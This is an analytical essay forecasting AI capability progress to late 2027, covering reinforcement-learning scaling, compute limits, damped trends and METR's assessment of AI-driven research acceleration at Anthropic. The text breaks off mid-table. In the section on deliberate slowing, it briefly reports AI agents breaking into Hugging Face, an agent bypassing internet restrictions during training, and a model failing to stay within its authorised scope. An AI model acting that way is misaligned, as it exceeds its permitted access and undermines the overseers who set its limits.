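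Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts to estimate how inefficient reinforcement learning is. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a reasoning model's score typically rises from 20% to 80% if it can use 100 times as much computing power while answering. Across the training of o1 and o3, OpenAI needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get a similar improvement, from about 26% to 88%. At this rate, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

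Developers could make such large increases because they started from almost no compute. The table shows total training compute after each tenfold increase, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| From 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| From 1 to 10 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
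| From 10 to 100 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Every row gives about the same improvement, but the first increases compute by 9% and the last multiplies it by more than nine. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the end of the second row by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that one or two more jumps in reasoning ability remained before further gains would require much more compute. He estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, that would require five new data centres for every chip in xAI's existing one, and five years of the world's electricity.

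Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that he expected a slight slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The timing fits the pace of earlier releases. OpenAI went from o1-preview to o3 in seven months and from o3 to GPT-5 in four, and Ord infers that each step used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last. At that pace, two more steps from late 2025 would take about a year, so this limit could start to constrain progress within the next twelve months.

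The commentary *METR Time Horizons* reaches a similar conclusion. Its best guess is that growth will slow during 2026 and 2027 and return to seven-month doublings once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. Progress would still be fast, and the gains of 2024 and 2025 would remain. The commentary estimates that those two years left models with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have produced.

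One reader of the commentary thought the slowdown was already visible in METR's 80% horizon, which seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. The author replied that the 50% horizon showed no such change and wanted more data. The capability index doesn't show a slowdown so far either, since its frontier has risen faster since GPT-5 than it did on average since GPT-4. But Ord's main prediction is about 2027, so fast progress in 2026 is only weak evidence against it.

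Ord also gave reasons why benchmarks might not show the slowdown. METR's horizons could keep rising because developers let models use more computing power on each task, and METR's chart doesn't account for the cost of running a model. Early reasoning models got much of their improvement from writing about 30 times as many tokens, which adds to the cost of every use. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so benchmarks in programming and mathematics may overstate progress elsewhere. Forecasts of what businesses will find worth paying for may therefore need more caution than forecasts of the index.

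The weakest part of the argument is its evidence on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord had training curves from only one company, on one kind of test, and OpenAI has not published how much compute it spends on each stage. His projection also assumes that the method stays as inefficient as it was in 2025. If researchers find a way to learn more from each attempt, the last two rows of the table will require less compute.

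### Slower growth in computing power

A slowdown in computing power would affect every technique at once. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how much it would matter. They start with two assumptions:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. In the second, researchers improve that efficiency by running experiments, which use compute E. The exponent λ describes how much more experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under the second equation, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, then

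growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.

Slower compute growth thus slows progress in two ways, because developers have less compute for both training and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which together give a multiplier of 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon should grow each year by a factor of 4^0.89, or about 3.4, which is METR's original trend. If compute only doubles every year, the factor falls to about 1.85 and the doubling time rises to more than 13 months.

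The researchers tested the relationship by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope between the logarithm of compute and the logarithm of the horizon explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. That rose to 95% after they corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. However, the largest models fell slightly below the line, and the test covered only two families. The researchers don't regard it as decisive.

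They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information had reported. The horizon would reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon would reach it seven years later than if the trend continued. If returns to compute diminish, as results from the largest models in the test may indicate, even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late. Because OpenAI's projected compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028, the paper gives a reason to expect slower progress at the end of the decade but hardly changes a forecast for 2027.

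The model also treats compute as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out AI systems speeding up research without more compute. Including human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A more serious problem is that the formula is calibrated on a steady trend from 2019 to 2025, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that horizons began growing about twice as fast in 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth. Either something other than compute can change the rate for years at a time, or the extra growth was the one-off gain from reinforcement learning that Ord describes.

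### Money, electricity, chips and data

A November 2026 report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) supports part of the slowdown case. The study, based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The report's first conclusion, as listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that developers who build ever larger systems are running into limits on data and compute, and are turning to reasoning instead. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel expects them to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer thinking.

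The panel does not predict slower progress in any of its 12 main conclusions. Its final conclusion is that, if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. The limits the panel describes would take effect at different times.

The timing of a funding shortage is the hardest to predict. The panel concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in national statistics or company returns. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI companies' revenue is rising historically fast, but so is their spending on compute. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the expansion can continue for a few more years, after which it would cost trillions of dollars. Investors could lose confidence sooner. If a crash came in 2027, companies would probably cancel data centres planned for 2028 and 2029 first, since they have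 already bought or contracted for most of the compute they will train on next year.

Much the same is true of electricity and land for data centres. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. A large site takes a year or more to build, so these rejections will mostly reduce capacity after 2027.

The supply of chips may even speed up progress over the coming year. The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* explains that developers have enough compute to train larger models than most of their current hardware can run efficiently. Google's Ironwood chips, which Google and Anthropic are receiving in 2026, remove that obstacle, but Nvidia's equivalent, Rubin Ultra, will not be available in sufficient numbers until late 2028 or 2029. The author therefore expected the next increase in model size between late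 2026 and early 2027, which would add to progress just when reinforcement learning might contribute less.

Developers already face a shortage of new high-quality text, so the recent trend already includes its effects. Lowering next year's forecast because of the shortage counts those effects twice, unless the shortage is getting worse.

### Deliberate slowing

Developers may also choose to slow down. Several did in 2026, after their models had behaved dangerously. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools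 (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The company gave no date for resuming, but said it would do so when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It still released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

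In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September that deals with internal controls and outside auditors.

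Short pauses have little effect on a one-year forecast. With a four-month doubling time, a two-week halt in all progress would reduce the horizon's growth over the year from a factor of 8 to 7.4. A six-month halt would reduce it to 2.8, about the same effect as halving the growth rate all year.

These figures exaggerate the effect of a pause at one company, because a competitor can take the lead. Shelving a release reduces the capability available to the public, but not necessarily the capability the company has, while a pause in training also delays the next model. The probability of a long, industry-wide pause depends on incidents and politics, which trend lines don't measure, so it is better to estimate that probability separately than to slightly reduce the slope of the trend.

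### Damped trends

A forecaster who suspects a slowdown but can't date it can shrink the trend gradually. The standard method comes from Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie's *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). It estimates the current level and slope of a series, giving more weight to recent data, and then predicts

value after n periods = level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ)

The damping factor φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the forecast is the ordinary straight line, and at φ = 0 it predicts no change. In between, each period adds a fraction φ of what the previous one added, so the forecast eventually levels off at

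level + slope × φ / (1 − φ)

The table applies this to the capability index, starting from 174 with a slope of 14 points a year.

| Yearly damping factor | After one year | After two years | After five years | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 188 | 202 | 244 | none |
| 0.9 | 187 | 198 | 226 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 185 | 194 | 212 | 230 |

Even the stronger damping lowers the one-year forecast by less than three points, which corresponds to a time horizon about a third shorter. After five years the gap is 32 points, or more than six doublings. The damping factor has to match the length of the period, because a factor of 0.98 per month looks mild but compounds to 0.78 per year.

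Damping has a good record in forecasting competitions, in which researchers apply many methods to the same series and compare the forecasts with later data. Gardner and McKenzie found that it improved on straight-line trends across the 1,001 series of the first large competition, especially over longer periods. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared methods on 100,000 series. The average error was 12.7% for the damped trend, 13.8% for the undamped trend, and 13.6% for repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment, so the undamped trend was slightly less accurate than no trend.

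Most of those series came from business, economics and population statistics, where growth often fades or reverses. Technology may be different. Farmer and Lafond back-tested forecasts for 53 technologies and found no significant bias towards predicting too much progress, the bias that damping corrects. The competitions therefore justify a little damping for AI, perhaps a yearly factor near 0.9, but they are weak evidence for a sharp slowdown next year.

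### Following the curve to an absurd end

A quick way to show that an exponential must slow is to extend it until it predicts something impossible. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of AI companies' revenue at about tenfold a year. If a company's revenue is R, the world's annual output is W and revenue grows by a factor g each year, revenue overtakes world output after

ln(W / R) / ln(g) years

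Suppose the company's revenue is $50 billion a year and world output is $120 trillion. If its revenue grew tenfold each year, it would exceed world output in about three years and five months. If it grew threefold each year, it would do so in about seven years. One company's revenue can't plausibly exceed world output, so its growth must slow before then.

The check is much less informative about next year. After one year of tenfold growth the company would earn $500 billion, which would be extraordinary but possible, since it is less than Walmart's annual sales. The check gives only a latest date for the slowdown. If the slowdown is equally likely to start at any time within about three and a half years, the chance that it starts in the next twelve months is a little under 30%.

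This reasoning also works better for revenue than for capability, because nothing in economics or physics forbids a very long time horizon. If METR's fastest trend reaches tasks that would take a person thousands of working years, the comparison with one person's work loses its meaning, but that is a problem with the measure. Checking the inputs is more informative, because a training run can't use more electricity than the world generates. That limit gives only the latest date by which growth in inputs must slow. Progress may slow long before then, or continue afterward through better algorithms.

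### Slowdowns announced too early

The main reply to these arguments is that people have announced slowdowns before. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known advocate of building larger models, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and a new age of discovery had begun. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that quotes him, called it premature to declare scaling dead. In the following year METR's time horizon doubled about every three and a half months, faster than ever. Ge and colleagues' forecast went wrong a little over a year later.

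Sutskever may well have been right about pre-training. Ord also thinks that gains from larger pre-training runs had stalled by then. Overall progress sped up anyway because reasoning training took over, which someone watching only pre-training would have missed. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that infers a general slowdown from trouble with one method. It is weaker evidence that another method will arrive in time, because there have been only a few such cases, and nobody would be discussing the trend if no new method had taken over in them.

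The reply is strongest against the argument from shape, which includes no date for a slowdown. It has less force against Ord's argument, because the cost of each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning can be calculated once its share of training is known. That share is uncertain, but Ord's argument implies a likely slowdown in 2027, while the limits on money and electricity mostly take effect later. A return to seven-month doublings would add about nine points to the capability index in a year and put the frontier near 183 in November 2027, compared with about 189 if four-month doublings continue.

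## The case for expecting faster progress

A forecast of 189 on the capability index for November 2027 assumes that AI research will continue at its recent pace. People who expect faster progress point out that AI now does part of that research. Most of the data behind the trend lines come from years when models were too weak to help much, so the slopes show roughly how fast people improved AI by themselves. If AI now speeds those people up, past slopes understate next year's progress. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how this speedup could compound through what researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a more capable model arrives sooner and does more of the work on its successor, so that the next model also arrives sooner.

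One can accept that AI has sped up research without accepting that the pace will keep rising. A single speedup would make the index climb along a steeper straight line, while a speedup that causes further speedups would make it curve upwards. The evidence for a steeper line is now fairly good, but the evidence for an upward curve is still mostly theoretical.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR considered a large acceleration unlikely in principle, because returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

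The newsletter thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic let METR see. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and records of efficiency improvements in pre-training and reinforcement learning. It also saw staff numbers, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Its researchers interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff, though not about particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

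METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR equates the past year's progress with that of the two years before it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The data include unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times without the newest models.

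Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader ones.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though there are signs that this will change soon.

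METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months, and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or the compute for training and experiments. This counts against the argument that reinforcement learning is about to become too expensive, since METR saw internal data that Ord did not have. But METR is not confident in its conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

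Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. Readers can still see the index scores and fit their own lines to them, but most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of bottlenecks is missing. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team disagreed about them. The 80% figure deserves less weight in a forecast than the 1.9, because it is an informed guess and the 1.9 was measured with a known method.

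Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

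The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. Under its policy, the company reaches a threshold of dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that July's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

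### Productivity, research speed and capability progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

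A large rise in researchers' productivity can produce a small rise in the pace of capability progress, because some of the work at each stage in between doesn't get any faster. Productivity is how much useful work a researcher completes in a day. The speed of research is how quickly a laboratory finds better methods, which also depends on how long its experiments take to run. The pace of capability progress is how quickly the laboratory's models improve, which depends on training compute as well as on methods.

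If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − f) + f / s )

Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at coding and similar tasks, which take up 60% of their time. Their productivity rises by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.05), or 2.2. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, research becomes only 1.4 times as fast. Suppose also that half of capability progress comes from better methods and half from growth in training compute, roughly the split that Ho and colleagues found. Progress then becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.4, or about 1.2 times as fast. The table compares this with a case in which the 12-fold gain applies to everything a researcher does.

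| | 12 times as fast on 60% of the work | 12 times as fast on all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's productivity | 2.2 | 12 |
| Speed of research | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Pace of capability progress | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Under these assumptions, even researchers who worked infinitely fast could raise the pace of progress only 1.5-fold. METR's estimate implies a larger effect, so if METR is right, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Experiments may hold research back less than assumed, or AI may help researchers get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments and running them with less compute.

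Published estimates imply that productivity has a slightly larger effect on the pace of progress. Before METR's report, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a 1.6-fold rise in labour productivity would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. He added that, by Anthropic's own estimate, a fourfold rise would not quite double the pace. Both figures fit a rule in which the pace grows as productivity to the power of 0.39. By that rule, a true 12-fold gain would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and a 1.7-fold pace would require researchers to be about four times as productive.

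It is unclear whether they are. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI is as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed tend to overstate gains in value because some of the tasks people finish quickly with AI are ones they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

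Counts of code give a less subjective estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure and estimated with each that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, which may be wrong if AI writes longer programs. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

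### How the AI Futures Project turned the estimate into forecasts

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when very advanced AI will arrive, revised its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This is consistent with METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in a 1.9-fold pace is about 0.7, which matches the extra 0.7 in a 1.7-fold pace.

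The group mainly forecasts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It used several methods, with these results:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
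| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The extrapolation assumes that this skill keeps growing at the recent rate, with no further speed-up from automation. Its two dates depend on how the group treats uncertainty in the parameters. The estimate based on productivity per index point also has two dates, because one relies on the staff's self-reports while the other assumes that AI gave no meaningful help twelve months ago.

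For the last row, Lifland and colleagues used their existing full model but discarded every simulated history in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match METR's findings. In the remaining histories, automation can speed up research further, which is one reason they reach the milestone earlier than the simpler methods predict. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

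The authors now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

These methods are less independent than they may appear in the table. Most of them rely on Anthropic's index, its staff's opinions or METR's interpretation of both, so a mistake in the Anthropic data would affect several rows at once. They also forecast a milestone rather than a score, so they depend on how close current models are to that milestone. An index can rise exactly as predicted while the last few research skills prove harder than expected.

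The group's earlier forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. A result that surprising is evidence against the old model, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. If 4% was a fair prior, a report like METR's that was four times as likely if the speed-up were real than if it were not would raise the probability of the speed-up to only 14%. A report that was 20 times as likely would raise it to about 45%. Filtering the simulations skips this step because it treats the 1.7-fold pace as known. However, the 4% came from a model that the group now thinks was wrong, so it may have been much too low. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3.

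### What a faster pace adds in one year

METR's estimate also allows a direct forecast of the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent slope in METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the speed-up. The table applies these rates to the current public high score of 174. The last row assumes the pace doubles again during the coming year.

| Pace over the next year | Points gained | Index in November 2027 | Growth in time horizon |
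|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace before October 2025 | 15 | 189 | 8-fold |
| Its recent pace | 29 | 203 | 56-fold |
| Its recent pace, doubling over the year | 42 | 216 | 340-fold |

Applying the slope of Anthropic's index to the public one is only a rough guide, and the converted horizon figures are rougher still.

The last row depends on whether faster research leads to further acceleration. The equation for algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues used gives a simple test. Suppose that better algorithms also increase the research input in proportion, because the same chips can then do the work of more AI researchers. The efficiency of the algorithms, A, then grows at a rate that varies with its own level:

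growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If the benefit of extra research input outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas (λ larger than β), each improvement makes the next one come faster, even without more chips. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity, and Davidson's prediction in the earlier table holds only if it happens. If λ is smaller than β, the acceleration fades unless computing power also grows. The estimate of 0.95 for the ratio of λ to β at OpenAI is too close to 1 to show which is larger, especially since Whitfill and colleagues used it for the compute that experiments require, not for the work of AI researchers.

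### Whether each doubling gets easier

Growth in the time horizon could also accelerate without any speed-up in research. The AI Futures model has a parameter that sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier (below 1) or harder (above 1) than the one before, and by how much. If research continues at a steady pace, this parameter plays the same role as q in the formula for faster-than-exponential growth.

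Long-range forecasts depend heavily on this number. In one version of the model, raising it from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to produce an arrival in 2027, raising it from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034. The next table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes if research continues at a steady pace and the first doubling takes four months.

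| Difficulty parameter | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 31 |
| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.92 | 9.8 | 230 |
| 0.85 | 12.8 | 18,000 |

At 0.85, the formula reaches infinity after 27 months. Over one year, however, changing the value from 1.1 to 0.85 changes the forecast by less than a factor of two, so the forecast for 2027 depends much more on the accuracy of METR's estimate than on this value.

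The argument for a value below 1 is that people can complete very long tasks, so an AI system that matched them at everything would have no limit on its horizon. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Todd argues more practically that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. A reader of his essay replied that junior programmers who handle multi-week tasks well don't automatically become good at leading years-long projects.

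Whether progress speeds up depends largely on why models fail at long tasks. If long tasks are hard because they require insight, a sufficiently capable model might solve them all, but if they are hard because they have many steps, even a small chance of a fatal error at each step accumulates. If the error rate is constant throughout a task, doubling the horizon requires halving the rate, and an infinite horizon requires a model that never makes a fatal mistake. METR's longer tasks are harder and have more steps than its shorter ones, so we can't tell from its horizons alone which explanation is right.

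### A new speed-up or a late one

A different explanation for METR's result is that Anthropic was late to benefit from reasoning training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time they learned to reason at length. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were too weak in 2024 to help much, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should need a different explanation.

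This objection weakens METR's reasoning about causes. METR doubted that a breakthrough could explain a speed-up that lasted a year, but OpenAI's faster pace persisted after a change in training method. METR also mentions that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The timing of the industry's earlier acceleration also fits, since Epoch AI found a break around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that had not been a focus of reinforcement learning.

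Others dispute the size of the speed-up. dprkay refitted METR's chart and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the scores well. A jump raises the starting point for a forecast but doesn't recur each year. The earlier slope was 15 points a year, so the refit implies a gain of about 25 points over the next year instead of 29. METR's analysis rules out a jump with no change in slope.

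In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that is behind can use methods others have already shown to work, an advantage it loses once it leads. The public record partly fits this. METR found Anthropic's scores rising by about 29 points a year, but the industry's highest score has risen by about 19 a year since GPT-5. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed.

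If catching up were the main cause of the faster pace, Anthropic should have slowed down after it took the lead. But between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, its best score on the public index rose at roughly 28 points a year. The comparison mixes two editions of the index, and given the uncertainty in the first score alone, the rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 35. Still, this is some evidence that the frontier itself is now advancing faster, whatever started the speedup.

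The cause therefore matters less for a one-year forecast than for a longer one. If reasoning training explains Anthropic's acceleration, the index may keep rising at the faster rate until the method brings diminishing returns. If AI assistance explains it, the rise could speed up further as models improve. A score near 200 in November 2027 is consistent with both explanations, but only the second gives a reason to expect one near 216.

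### Benchmarks and real research tasks

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in actual research. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI systems succeed at tasks inside the companies. Naam estimates from this data that the systems complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons converted from index scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google estimate.

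Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled outsiders, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects the difference between tidy test problems and ordinary research. METR similarly acknowledges that Anthropic's index may overstate progress because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, the time horizon on real tasks would grow as fast as the benchmark horizon but lag it by about 20 months, since 33-fold is about five doublings at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But four months is a short record, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate.

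Naam's figures are also consistent with METR's account of how the acceleration works. Researchers can save a lot of time by delegating many short tasks and checking the results, which matches what Anthropic's staff told METR. Full automation would require agents that complete long, poorly defined projects unsupervised, and the data from OpenAI and Google show little sign of that yet. A forecaster can therefore expect the index to rise steeply over the next year and still doubt that AI systems will be running the research by then.

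## The case for assuming one more year of progress and then a stop

Forecasters who expect slower, steady or faster progress put the capability index between about 183 and 216 in November 2027, and they disagree far more about the years after that. Without settling that disagreement, a planner can ask what would follow if AI improved for one more year and then stopped. Under this stop assumption, nobody trains a model after a stated date that is more capable than the best ones that exist at that date. People can reason from the assumption without believing it, just as an engineer can work out whether a bridge would stand with one cable missing.

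The assumption is useful because people disagree mostly about distant years. The forecasts from METR's trend lines, for example, differ far less after one year than after five. A conclusion that follows from the models of late 2027 needs only the one-year forecast, so people who expect a plateau in 2028 and people who expect AI to surpass humans by 2030 may both accept it.

People who expect AI progress to stop after a year and people who expect it to continue can both accept a plan only if it works in either case. Assuming a stop covers only one of these cases, so the planner still has to check that the plan works if progress continues.

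### Who reasons this way

The best-known version comes from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI at work. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he points out that a billion people already use generative AI every week, and says "we could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption". He doesn't expect a stop, and NAB Amplify, which covers broadcasting, reports that he calls a static world the least likely of his four scenarios for AI. Even if AI did stand still, he thinks companies would spend another decade making existing models work better with their tools and in their industries. In Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, he also says that AI laboratories see no barrier to further progress and have been right so far.

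The ten-year figure is Mollick's judgement, not a calculation. He also assumes that progress stops today, and it is less artificial to assume that it stops after one more year. Developers have already secured most of next year's compute, so only something drastic would prevent all improvement before the end of 2027.

Economists hold AI's abilities fixed for a different reason, to separate the effects of what AI can do from the effects of how people use it. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", in which AI helps people but never replaces a worker or a researcher, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace both. In Tool World, AI adds an average of about 0.2 percentage points to yearly economic growth. Tool World is a weaker restriction than the stop assumption, because the tools can keep getting better as long as they remain tools. Acemoglu's ten-year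 estimate of AI's economic effect comes closer to assuming a stop, because all its inputs describe the systems of the early 2020s.

None of these sources gives a general method for reasoning from an assumed stop, but their examples suggest one. The planner chooses a date, decides exactly what stops, describes the models that will exist by then, works out the consequences, and then drops the assumption to see which consequences change.

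### Choosing the date and what stops

Suppose progress stops on 1 December 2027. That date should refer to when a model finishes training, because labs often keep models for months before releasing them. Better models could therefore still be released well into 2028 without contradicting the assumption.

"AI progress stops" can mean several things, and some of them would leave a good deal of progress.

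| What stops | What can still improve |
|---|---|
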